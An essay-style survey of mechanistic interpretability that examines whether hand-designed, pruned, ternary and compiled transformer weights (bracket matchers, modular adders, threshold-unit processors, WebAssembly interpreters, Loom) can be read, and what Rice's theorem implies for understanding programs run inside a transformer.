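- The smaller transformer has L layers, and its MLPs have two layers with ReLU. None of its weight matrices can make a vector longer, and it has no separate output matrix.
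- The large transformer has 4L layers, and its MLPs have four. Each weight is a random number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. Its residual stream is wider than the smaller transformer's by a logarithmic factor, and its attention and MLP layers are wider by about L times a logarithmic factor.
- Pruning can set any individual weight to zero but can't change the others. Each normalisation step has an extra weighted path around it.
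- The input has N tokens, and none of their vectors is longer than 1.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, some way of pruning the large transformer gives outputs within ε of the smaller one's. The width the large transformer needs grows only logarithmically in 1/δ and 1/ε.

The proof works because, given enough random numbers, some selection of them adds up to almost any value. For example, keeping the first and last of 0.62, 0.48 and −0.35 gives 0.27. Two pruned layers imitate each layer of the smaller transformer, so the imitation uses 2L layers in total. The other 2L layers pass their input on almost unchanged and can be anywhere in the network.

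A single matrix may therefore not reveal what the network does. For any matrix in the large transformer and any two smaller transformers that compute different things, one can, with high probability, prune the large transformer to imitate either of them and get the same pruned matrix both times. This is possible because the matrix can be in a layer that only passes its input on.

The pruned networks have zeros too, like the hand-designed ones, but their remaining weights are random numbers. What each pruned network computes therefore depends on which weights remain, so zeros alone don't give the remaining connections a meaning.

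The theorem is a fairly limited argument against interpreting trained networks. It proves that misleading matrices can exist, but not that gradient descent produces them, and it applies only to inspecting one matrix in isolation. Two networks that compute different things must differ somewhere, so the theorem doesn't rule out analysing the whole network. Wen and colleagues say that a particular model can still be understood at the level of circuits.

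An attention pattern that looks meaningful can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy strings of brackets, and it did so with over 90% accuracy. Its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which doesn't help in copying an opening one. The network can copy without using attention because the residual stream already carries each token forward.

### Counting and lookup in later trained models

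Huang and colleagues have since interpreted whole networks of this kind. Their decompiler reduced a transformer trained on one type of bracket, nested up to four deep, to a four-line program. The program attends equally to every token so far, which gives the fractions that are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. After "((", these are 2/3, 0 and 1/3. The difference between the first two is twice the start marker's fraction, so the depth is 2. An MLP then allows another opening bracket if the depth is below four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the sequence if it is zero.

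A reader would learn almost nothing from this model's attention map, yet the complete program is simple. For depths of two and 12, the decompiled programs give opening and closing brackets unequal attention and compensate for it later, much as the balance condition permits. The decompiler failed for a depth of three because it couldn't replace the model's normalisation steps with linear ones. These models handle only one type of bracket, so they can count brackets without remembering which type is open. A later section describes a nesting-depth circuit in a sparse language model trained on code.

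In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer, one-head transformers on a much harder language, Dyck(20, 10), and did find the lookup. In their models with 64 residual coordinates, the second layer gave about 98% or more of its attention to the matching opening bracket. On four harder variants of the task, blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point.

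It isn't clear why these models learned the lookup when most of Wen and colleagues' didn't. They may have had too few coordinates for Wen and colleagues' cancelling construction, which uses a separate direction for each combination of bracket type and depth. Dyck(2, 4) needs only eight directions, which fit easily into 50 coordinates, but Dyck(20, 10) would need 200, and these models have at most 64 coordinates. A lookup only has to retrieve one bracket's type. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the two groups' training data and position signals also differed.

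Sharma and colleagues could also roughly recover each bracket's depth from the models' final layer. Removing the directions that encoded depth hardly affected accuracy, so they conclude that the models don't use those directions for prediction. But attention has already found the opening bracket by the final layer, so the removal may have come too late to matter. When they instead removed directions of this kind from the queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket dropped by at least 78 percentage points. This fits Yao and colleagues' design, which uses depth only to direct attention.

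Even on this task, training didn't always produce the same circuit. One additional run reached similar accuracy with its specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second, so a reader who expected the usual circuit would have looked in the wrong layer.

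## Networks whose weights are only −1, 0 and +1

The bracket networks could use any numbers as weights, and training found many different solutions. A network that can only use −1, 0 and +1 has fewer options. In *supposing the 1bit llm paper pans out*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant expected such networks to help interpretability a lot, because three values are easier to understand than arbitrary real numbers. That is true of a single weight, but nobody can identify even a two-input gate from its weights alone.

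### The same weights in AND and OR gates

A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights are 1. The total is then the number of inputs that equal 1, so the unit computes OR if the threshold is 1 and AND if it is 2. Networks usually store the threshold as a bias, here −1 or −2, and the unit outputs 1 when the total plus the bias is at least 0.

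The same thing happens with larger weights. In *threshold-binarytothermometer*, a small circuit published by the user phanerozoic, every unit has the weights 4, 2 and 1, which turn three bits into a number. The first unit has a bias of −1 and checks whether the number is at least 1, the second has a bias of −2 and checks whether it is at least 2, and so on.

XOR, which is on when exactly one input is on, needs a second layer. A single unit would need a negative bias b to stay off for (0, 0). To switch on for (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would need w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be at least 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is at least −b, which is positive. The unit would therefore also switch on for (1, 1), where XOR is off.

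With two layers, the first computes OR and NAND (weights −1 and −1, bias 1), and the second computes AND of the two results:

| Inputs | OR | NAND | AND of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last unit has the same weights and bias as any other AND gate, and it is the final step of XOR only because of its inputs.

Small weights are enough for any Boolean circuit because engineers can build every such circuit out of NAND gates, and a NAND gate needs only two weights of −1 and a bias of 1. The price is more units and more layers. Norton (2026), in *threshold-computers*, a library of circuits made of threshold units, originally compared large binary numbers with single units whose weights went up to 2³¹. For two-bit numbers a and b, such a unit checks whether

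2a₁ + a₀ − 2b₁ − b₀ ≥ 0

Norton later replaced these units with several layers that use only the weights −1, 0 and +1 and work through the numbers one bit at a time. The restriction made each weight simpler but spread one comparison over many units. I suspect most people would find the original easier to read, because its weights are ordinary place values.

### Short descriptions of the numbers

A weight with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information, while language models usually store each weight in 16 bits. The company PrismML used three-valued weights to shrink a language model with 27 billion weights from about 54 GB to 5.9 GB, according to *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026). The smaller file still describes 27 billion weights, and it doesn't show what any of them is for.

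Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) made the description even shorter in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* ("ternary" means having three values). In their format, one bit records whether a weight is zero, and if it isn't, a second bit records its sign. If a share z of the weights is zero, this takes an average of 2 − z bits per weight. The format beat the usual one on 26 of the 29 ternary language models they tested, and they didn't need to know anything about what the models compute.

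Their count of zeros also shows that three-valued weights provide little sparsity. Between 30% and 51% of the weights were zero, depending on the model, compared with 89% in the two-digit adder. In Microsoft's two-billion-parameter BitNet model, 42% were zero, so a neuron with 1,000 inputs would typically still have about 580 connections.

Forcing more weights to zero harms ternary models less than ordinary ones. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) describes models in which at most two of every four consecutive weights could be nonzero. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 5.7% in the ternary model and by 18.8% in the 16-bit one. This might make sparser ternary models practical, though this quota of zeros has nothing to do with what the weights mean.

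### How training produces three values

Most ternary language models descend from BitNet, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *BitNet*, introduced with weights of −1 and +1. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) added zero. The two versions round a matrix of ordinary weights W as follows:

Binary(W) = Sign(W − mean of W)

Ternary(W) = RoundClip(W / (γ + ε), −1, 1)

Here γ is the average absolute value of the weights, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. RoundClip rounds to the nearest whole number and then limits the result to between −1 and 1.

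The weights 0.9, −0.2, 0.05 and −0.65 have an average absolute value of 0.45. Dividing by it gives 2, −0.44, 0.11 and −1.44, which round to the nearest ternary values, 1, 0, 0 and −1. The binary version instead subtracts the mean, 0.025, which leaves 0.875, −0.225, 0.025 and −0.675. Keeping only the signs gives 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the small third weight now counts as much as the first.

Gradient descent can't adjust the rounded weights directly, because a small change to a weight usually doesn't change what it rounds to. As *Tequila* (2025) explains, training normally keeps the full-precision weights and lets small updates build up in them. The network computes with the rounded versions, but the training procedure calculates the updates roughly as if the rounding weren't there, a method called the straight-through estimator. After training, only the rounded weights and a scale factor remain.

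A zero in such a network means the hidden weight was smaller than about half the average size. If the hidden weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the rule turns about 31% of them into zeros, whatever the network has learned. In Tracr's compiled programs, by contrast, a zero means one variable doesn't depend on another.

### Addition on a circle

The most direct test of whether discrete weights make a trained transformer easier to interpret uses addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had already explained how a transformer with ordinary weights does this addition.

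Their network had one layer, 128 residual coordinates, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Like MicroAdder, it learned by grokking, and it jumped to a general method after around 10,000 passes through the data.

The network places each number on a circle and adds angles. A clock, which adds modulo 12, shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, so 8 is (−0.5, −0.87) and 7 is (−0.87, −0.5). Two identities from trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

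cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The result, (0, 1), is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c

This is largest when c is the right answer. But the candidates 2 and 4 score 0.87, not far behind the 1 for the correct answer, and with 113 numbers on the circle the closest rivals would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles and adds up the scores. On the second circle in this example, each hour is 150° instead of 30°:

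| Candidate | 30° per hour | 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113.

They found the circles by rewriting the embedding (the matrix that turns numbers into vectors) as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable presence, and the rest of the network used five of those. The weights are sparse when written in terms of these waves. The matrix that maps neurons to scores also consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only those ten directions in the neurons' activity halved the loss, while removing them made the network worse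 than guessing.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the MLP computes but not how its ReLU neurons compute it. It also describes later work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that changing the attention can lead a network to learn a different method, nicknamed "pizza", instead of this one, nicknamed "clock". Even so, Barez and colleagues treat the trigonometric account as the recovered algorithm in their 2026 survey.

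### Li's test with discrete weights

Modular addition also has a much simpler solution, which is to add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. N8python's hand-set adder does this with 10 instead of 113. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, hoped that a network with discrete weights might learn a discrete method like this, which would be easier for people to understand than sines and cosines.

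Li trained one-layer transformers with binary and ternary weights, using BitNet's rounding formulas and the straight-through estimator. The networks had the same dimensions and optimiser settings as the one Nanda and colleagues studied, but Li added an RMSNorm step before the output and trained for 10,000 passes through the data instead of 40,000. The embedding and output matrices stayed at full precision because Li couldn't get the network to train otherwise.

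The discrete networks learned something very similar to the trigonometric method. A few frequencies stood out in their embeddings and output scores. They also grokked, but only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They usually grokked sooner than the full-precision network.

But the pattern was noisier. In the full-precision network, a formula using a single frequency accounts for most of what a typical neuron does. It fitted the binary network's neurons clearly less well, and the ternary network fell in between. Li concluded that the discrete networks were, if anything, harder to interpret with the same techniques. The ternary network's extra weight value didn't improve its performance either. Its loss settled at about 0.03, compared with 0.01 for the binary network.

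Li left the embedding and the output matrix unrestricted, and these matter most. The embedding places the numbers on the circles, and the output matrix compares the result with each candidate. Going by the dimensions, about 87% of the weights were discrete, but the remaining 13% could hold cosines and sines as precisely as in any other network. A fully ternary network would have to build its circles out of −1, 0 and +1, and might learn a different method more easily.

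Li also acknowledges that the evidence doesn't show which algorithm the networks learned. Matching frequencies are consistent with both the clock and the pizza method. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies to see whether accuracy dropped, but Li doesn't report doing this. The study covers only one task and the most basic way of training discrete weights.

Li gives two general reasons to expect the same result elsewhere. The first is that a full-precision network can use the same weights as any ternary network, so ternary networks are unlikely to learn better algorithms. I don't find this convincing, because a restriction could still help by ruling out solutions that are hard to read. The second, stronger reason is that training still uses gradient descent on hidden full-precision weights, which makes it unlikely to arrive at a fundamentally different, discrete algorithm.

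### Ternary language models since 2024

Ternary models have grown much larger since Li's experiment. *CAT-Q* (2026) describes a method that converted trained models of up to 235 billion parameters to ternary weights. PrismML reports in *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* (2026) that its ternary model kept 98.2% of the original model's benchmark performance. Even the embedding and output matrix were ternary in the first Bonsai 27B, so the obstacle Li ran into isn't fundamental.

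Nobody seems to have reverse-engineered one of these models or repeated Li's experiment with every matrix discrete. Models converted from ordinary ones are poor places to look for new, simpler algorithms, because they start with whatever the original had learned. Models trained as ternary from the start, like Microsoft's, would be a better test.

Restricting the weights to a few values doesn't seem to make each neuron stand for one thing, though the evidence is indirect. The LessWrong post *toy models of superposition what about bitnets* repeats several of the experiments by Elhage, Hume and colleagues on overlapping features, using BitNet-style layers. The features overlapped much as they did in the original experiments. When each feature was active about 3% of the time, the discrete network had somewhat less overlap and a tidier arrangement. The author warns that this is too little work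 for strong conclusions.

Studies of larger models give mixed results. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found no drastic changes in how neurons behaved in models reduced to four or eight bits per weight, but they didn't test ternary weights. *When the Circuit Dissolves* (2026), a blog post by the company Divinci AI, reports that 64 directions accounted for about 85% of the variation in certain MLP matrices in ordinary models, but about 10% in two low-bit models, close to what random matrices would give. Three models with four-bit or eight-bit weights later gave the same result, so the cause isn't specific to ternary weights. The measurement is also a weak guide to function, since the models still answered questions correctly.

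Some statistics are easy to read from ternary weights, such as the share that are zero. The 2026 paper *TernaryLM* reports that in the small language model of the same name, 60–62% of the weights in the middle layers were zero, compared with roughly half in the early and late layers. We can see from these figures where the connections are densest, but not what any layer does.

### A processor made of ternary matrices

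Norton's *threshold-computers* uses the same three weight values for a network that someone designed. One version, `neural_matrix8`, is a complete eight-bit processor in the form of 108 ternary matrices. It isn't a transformer, as it has no attention. Its input is a vector of 173 bits:

| Part of the processor | Bits |
|---|---|
| Position in the program | 4 |
| Four registers, which hold the numbers in use | 32 |
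| Flags, such as "the last result was zero" | 4 |
| Stack pointer | 4 |
| Halt bit | 1 |
| Memory (16 bytes) | 128 |

Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix W, adds small integer biases b and applies a step function H, which turns negative numbers into 0 and everything else into 1:

next vector = H(W × vector + b)

One pass through all 108 layers carries out one instruction and outputs a new 173-bit vector. This vector is fed back in as the next input until the halt bit is on.

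Norton checked the matrices against ordinary integer arithmetic on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers for each of ten operations, including addition, multiplication and division. The matrices also matched a version of the processor built from separate gates.

Even without labels, these matrices are far easier to read than Li's networks. Every value that passes between the units is 0 or 1, so a reader can list everything a two-input unit does in four rows, as in the XOR table. The nonzero weights show which units feed which. The weights in Li's networks are just as simple, but they multiply quantities that can take many values, and each neuron adds up many of them. Much of the benefit people hoped to get from discrete weights may come from discrete signals and few inputs per unit.

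Still, the matrices alone leave out most of what an engineer would want to know. Many units have a single weight of 1 and a bias of −1, and only copy a bit so that a later layer can use it. A memory bit that an instruction doesn't change has to pass through all 108 layers, mostly by copying. A reader would need to remove these copies and then work out which of the remaining gates belong together.

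The gate-level version of the processor supplies this information. One of its weight tensors has this name:

```
arithmetic.ripplecarry8bit.fa7.ha2.sum.layer1.or.weight
```

These weights belong to an adder for eight-bit numbers, which has a full adder for each bit. `fa7` is the full adder for the highest bit, and `ha2` is the second of its two half adders. A half adder computes the sum of two bits with XOR and the carry with AND. The weights are for the OR gate in the first layer of that XOR, so they are the familiar pair of 1s. The name gives the gate's place in the calculation, and the file also lists where the gate's inputs come from.

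Norton's smallest processor has only one kind of instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different part of the program if the result is zero or negative. A single threshold unit uses two bits, one for "zero" and one for "negative", to decide whether to jump. With weights limited to −1, 0 and +1, this unit has to be an OR gate with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1, the same numbers as every other OR gate in the machine. A reader can tell that this one decides every jump in the program only by tracing the wiring or reading its name, `subleq.leq`.

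A patient reader could recover some of these labels. For example, they could identify the highest bit of a number from the direction in which carries travel, and tell which instruction adds and which multiplies by trying out inputs. This works because the processor's designer built it from standard parts that other engineers would recognise.

Connecting such circuits to a trained language model brings back the difficulties of interpreting trained weights. Norton tested SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, on 2,000 problems with eight-bit numbers, and it got 11.9% right. The threshold circuits make no mistakes on such problems if they receive the right bits. But the language model doesn't represent numbers as neat bits, so Norton's design needs a trained component with about 4.4 million parameters to extract them. Verifying every gate of the adder therefore doesn't show whether it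 is adding the numbers in the question.

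## A computer built into transformer weights

Norton's processor has no attention, but a transformer's weights can also implement a computer. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer from the company Percepta whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C code can be compiled to. An interpreter is a program that runs another program one instruction at a time. Here the other program is part of the transformer's input, and the transformer writes the result of each step as tokens.

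The model is a small, standard transformer with seven layers, 36 residual coordinates and 18 attention heads per layer. It ran a compiled Sudoku solver that solved a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes.

Tzamos's simplest example is 3 + 5. The program puts 3 on a stack, puts 5 on top of it, replaces both with their sum and outputs the result. After each of the first three instructions, the transformer writes a number as four bytes, then a token that records, among other things, how the stack's height changed. The numbers are 3, 5 and 8, and the height changes are +1, +1 and −1. The transformer does the addition itself, whereas chatbots usually handle such tasks by writing code for a separate program to run.

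### Compiled or trained?

Tzamos's post is ambiguous about where the weights came from. It says the model "learns an interpreter", which suggests training, but the next sentence mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights".

The rest of the evidence suggests that the interpreter's weights were compiled. Percepta has published code called `transformer-vm`, described as "Compile programs directly into transformer weights". An independent port of this code, *mlx-transformer-vm*, lists "analytical weight construction" among the parts still to be copied. Percepta's later post, *Constructing an LLM-Computer*, is also about turning ordinary programs into weights, according to *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*, a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur. The interpreter's weights are therefore hand-designed, like those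 of Tracr's programs.

### Attention as memory

A computer's memory has to return whatever is at a given address. Percepta's transformer does this with attention heads that have only two dimensions. The entry at address j has the key (2j, −j²), and a head that needs address i uses the query (i, 1). The score is

(i, 1) · (2j, −j²) = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The first term, i², is the same for every entry. The second is zero when j equals i and negative otherwise, so the entry at address i scores highest. N8python's adder uses the same parabola to choose a digit.

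Suppose a program has four instructions and the next one to run is at address 2:

| Address j | Instruction | Key | Score for the query (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PUSH 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | PUSH 5 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| 2 | ADD | (4, −4) | 4 |
| 3 | HALT | (6, −9) | 3 |

The right entry scores only 1 higher than its neighbours, whatever the address. An ordinary softmax would give ADD about 57% of the attention and mix in the instructions on either side. Tzamos therefore uses hard attention, as Yao and colleagues do in their bracket design, so the head reads only the highest-scoring entry.

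The scores also need precise arithmetic, because they grow with the square of the address while the lead stays at 1. Single-precision numbers can't represent every whole number above 16,777,216, which is 4,096², so lookups could start to go wrong beyond address 4,096.

Percepta chose two-dimensional keys for speed. If you plot the keys as points on a plane, the one with the highest score for any query lies on the outer edge of the set. A suitable data structure can find that key in time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, which makes runs of millions of steps practical.

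Attention can also keep a running total. If all the keys are equal, a head averages the values so far, and multiplying that average by the number of values gives their sum. For example, computing 3 + 5 on a stack takes two pushes, which each raise the stack's height by 1, and an addition, which lowers it by 1. The average change is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 gives a height of 1. Yao and colleagues' first layer computes bracket depth from a similar average. Percepta's transformer uses such sums to track the stack's height and the instruction pointer, which is the address of the next instruction.

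### One instruction, step by step

A smaller version is easier to follow. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a post on austegard.com, describes how a software architect and an AI agent rebuilt the design in a day and a half, without Percepta's code or weights. Their transformer has 964 compiled parameters and 12 operations, and uses five of its 18 attention heads. Its output matched an ordinary interpreter's token for token on every test program, including loops that computed Fibonacci numbers and multiplied by repeated addition.

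The program in the table above has three working instructions, PUSH 3, PUSH 5 and ADD, and a HALT to end the run. After the two PUSH instructions, the stack holds 3 in slot 0 and 5 in slot 1, and the instruction pointer is 2. The third instruction then runs as follows:

1. **Fetch.** One head looks up address 2 in the program with the query (2, 1) and gets the code for ADD. Another head fetches the instruction's argument, which ADD doesn't need but PUSH does.
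2. **Read the stack.** The queries (1, 1) and (0, 1), applied to the stack's entries, return 5 and 3.
3. **Dispatch.** The MLP, also known as the feed-forward layer, has separate weights for each operation. The code for ADD switches on the weights that add the two values, which gives 8.
4. **Write.** The transformer appends 8 to its trace as the new content of slot 0. The stack's height falls to 1, and the instruction pointer moves to 3, where it will find HALT.

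In Percepta's version of the MLP, each hidden unit computes ReLU(gate) × value. During an ADD, a unit for addition could have a gate of 1 and a value of 3 + 5, while a unit for subtraction has a gate of 0. Their outputs would sum to 8.

The write step can't erase anything, because a transformer that produces one token at a time can only add to its history. Slot 0 now has two entries, the old 3 and the new 8, and both have the key (0, 0). If a later instruction looked up slot 0 using only these keys, the two entries would tie, and hard attention would average them to 5.5. The lookup therefore also has to favour recent entries. A small bonus for later tokens, like the position term in Yao and colleagues' design, would be enough.

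A reader who knows this much can predict the effect of many changes. Flipping the sign of the top stack value in the weights for ADD would make the program compute 3 − 5 and output −2, and any other program that used ADD would subtract too. Disabling the head that fetches arguments would leave ADD working, but PUSH wouldn't receive the number to push.

According to austegard.com, adding an operation takes a new row in the MLP and sometimes another head. A later version, described in oaustegard's *llm-as-computer*, has 55 operations, including multiplication, function calls and access to a larger memory. The original 12 don't have to become harder to read as more are added, because each operation has its own place in the MLP.

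### Training an interpreter instead

The architect and the agent also tried to train a transformer to do the same job. It learned to look up both numbers on the stack but struggled to add them. After training on easier programs, it produced 39 perfect traces out of 50. The design worked immediately when they went back to setting the weights analytically, so the architecture wasn't the obstacle.

Training can succeed with a different setup. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a standard transformer trained on step-by-step traces of random programs in MicroPy, a small programming language. The trained model then ran human-written programs absent from its training data and got every token right.

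If an interpreter's weights are compiled, one can check each operation and lookup, and then conclude that programs made from them will run correctly, within the limits of memory and precision. A perfect test score for a trained interpreter is good evidence that it will run similar programs correctly, but it could still fail on an unusual program, and how it works would still be unknown.

### Computers in a loop

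Giannou, Rajput and colleagues had already shown how to program a transformer by setting its weights in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023). Papailiopoulos, who maintains the adder contest, is a co-author. The transformer runs in a loop, with the output of each pass becoming the input to the next. The input holds both the instructions and the memory. One version has a single instruction, the same subtract-and-jump that Norton's smallest processor uses.

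*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) reduces that machine's ten layers to eight and increases the number of operations to 22. Loom's entire state is a grid of numbers, by default 155 rows by 1,024 columns. Each pass carries out one instruction and overwrites the old state. Percepta's transformer instead keeps a record of every step, so its input keeps growing.

Loom finds an address by comparing binary digits instead of using the parabola. It writes each address as ten digits, with −1 in place of 0. A head multiplies each digit of the instruction pointer by the corresponding digit of each column's address and adds up the products. A perfect match scores 10, and an address with one wrong digit scores 8. The head's query matrix has just 20 nonzero entries, all equal to 1.

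The MLP recognises operations in a similar way. In a shortened three-digit code, for example, operation 5 is 101, or (+1, −1, +1). Its gate uses the same three numbers as weights and has a bias of −2.5. If the code matches, the gate computes 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and switches on. If one digit is wrong, it computes 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and ReLU returns 0. The real codes have ten digits, so the bias is −9.5.

These weights are sparse, take few values and have named coordinates, but Loom also shares parts between operations. Each of the 22 operations prepares two numbers, and the same layer subtracts one from the other. For example, Loom can load a value x from memory by computing x − 0.

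The subtraction layer finds each binary digit of the result with three pairs of ReLU neurons. Each pair forms a step like the one that detects a carry in N8python's adder. To find the twos digit of 5 − 3, the layer uses only the last two binary digits of each number, 01 and 11, which are 1 and 3 in decimal. Their difference is −2. By the rule for this position, the digit is 1 if the difference is −2, −1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise, so the twos digit is 1. This is correct, since 5 − 3 is 2, or 10 in binary. Turkcan proved that the rule works for numbers of any length and checked all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers.

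So the layer's weights have a complete and verified explanation. But a reader can't tell from the weights alone whether the layer is currently doing arithmetic, comparing two numbers or copying one, because that depends on the instruction.

### The interpreter and the program

Loom's weights explain what each instruction does, but the machine's behaviour depends on which instructions someone puts in the input and in what order. Loom can run a game of Snake, a Sudoku solver or a game with simple 3D graphics without any change to its weights. In the small reimplementation, replacing ADD with SUB in the input changes the result from 8 to −2 without changing any of the 964 parameters.

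A reader could understand every weight in this machine and still not know whether it will solve a puzzle or run forever. This problem differs from those of MicroAdder's reused matrix and a rotated Tracr program, where the weights themselves are hard to interpret.

Tzamos promises that if the compiled Sudoku solver is correct, the transformer's execution is correct as well. But the transformer will also reproduce any bug in the solver, and checking the weights will not reveal it.

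A transformer's behaviour can depend on its input in this way without an instruction set. *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* proves that a single two-layer attention module with fixed weights can imitate a whole class of algorithms, including some common machine-learning methods, through changes to the prompt alone.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property, such as never outputting 8. The theorem applies to programs that can run without limit, and it covers every property of what a program computes, except trivial ones that all programs have or that none have.

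The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Suppose someone had a tool that could always tell whether a program ever outputs 8. To find out whether some program P finishes, they could write a new program that runs P, discards P's output, and then outputs 8. The new program outputs 8 if and only if P finishes, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A similar construction works for the other properties.

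The theorem concerns what programs compute, so it doesn't rule out checking how a program is written, such as whether it contains an ADD instruction. It also doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program. For example, four lines of reasoning are enough to show that the 3 + 5 program outputs 8 and stops.

It also doesn't apply to bounded computation. Running a program on a given input for a million steps shows whether it outputs 8 within that limit. Even without a time limit, a machine with fixed memory has a finite number of possible states. If it returns to an earlier state with no new input, it will repeat itself forever, so running it for long enough always shows what it does.

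Loom is such a machine. Its default configuration has 64 eight-bit data cells and a ten-bit instruction pointer, which alone allow 2⁵²² combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁷. In principle, an exhaustive search could therefore answer any question about what a program on Loom computes, but no one could ever complete a search of that size.

The time needed to test every input becomes an obstacle long before that. A program that takes two eight-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, few enough to test them all. Two 32-bit numbers, the size that Percepta's example uses, give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs, which would take more than 580,000 years to test at a million runs per second. A proof can sometimes replace the tests, as Turkcan's does for subtraction, but someone has to find one for each program.

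### Reading the program

For many programs, none of this is a failure of interpretability, because anyone can read the program in the input. The 3 + 5 example is easier to understand than any trained circuit, and programmers have decades of experience using debuggers and other tools to understand longer programs. A reader who understands the weights can also be sure that ADD means addition, which makes the program worth reading. With a trained interpreter, the reader would have to assume that ADD means addition.

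Reading the program helps most when it is short, it is fixed before the run starts, and its original source code is available. Loom's Snake has 210 instructions, and most people would rather read the C code it came from, where the variables have names. A program that a language model writes during the run is harder to review in advance, though one could stop the run and inspect the program before it executes.

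Tzamos argues that running a program inside the transformer is more transparent than calling an outside tool, because every intermediate step appears in the output, so a reader can find the exact step where something went wrong. But the transformer produces more than 30,000 tokens per second, so a run of nearly three minutes could leave a trace of about five million tokens. The trace also covers only one input, and a different Sudoku would produce a different trace.

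Some inputs act as programs but don't look like programs. In the construction from *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, the prompt encodes an algorithm's parameters as numbers in the token vectors. Someone with the whole prompt would still have to work out what those numbers do, much as they would when interpreting weights.

Putting the program in the weights instead of the input, as Tracr does and as Tzamos proposes for larger programs, would make the weights determine the behaviour again. But the program would be no simpler, and a designer can also choose weights whose function is hard to work out.

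A program compiled into a transformer's weights may itself be a trained network. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on Qwenputer, a computer that the programmer Divyansh Agrawal compiled into the weights of an existing language model. In LM2, a trained language model is compiled into the weights of another, the host. Someone who knows how the compiler works can explain how the host runs the compiled model, but the compiled model's own weights are no easier to interpret than they were before.

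## Text and image classifiers written weight by weight

A designer can copy the exact rules for addition, bracket matching or running a program into weights, but nobody has exact rules for deciding whether a film review is positive or whether a photo shows a frog. The Tracr paper describes compiling a full language model as unlikely. Classifying text and images is a smaller job, and a designer can at least try rules of thumb.

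### A grammar rule in an attention head

The LessWrong essay *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* describes transformers with weights set by hand for crude language tasks, such as translating about 150 English sentences into French. Every coordinate of the residual stream has a name. The word "apple", for example, has a 1 in the coordinates "apple", "noun" and "singular", and zeros elsewhere.

One attention head separates "She saw a red apple" from the incomplete "She saw a red". A query weight of 1 connects "adjective" to a coordinate called x1, and a key weight of 1 connects "noun" to the same coordinate. "Red" therefore scores 1 with "apple" and 0 with everything else. Multiplying the scores by a large number before the softmax directs nearly all of the attention from "red" to "apple". The value weights then write a 1 to a coordinate called "licensed", and a later layer can reject sentences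 that contain an unlicensed adjective.

In "She saw a red", every score for "red" is 0. The essay gives the head's output there as 0, but a softmax would spread the attention evenly over the four words and the start and end markers. The value weights also respond to verbs and adjectives, so "saw" and "red" itself would make "red" one-third licensed. The position signals, which the example omits, should fix this by making "red" attend to the next token, the end marker.

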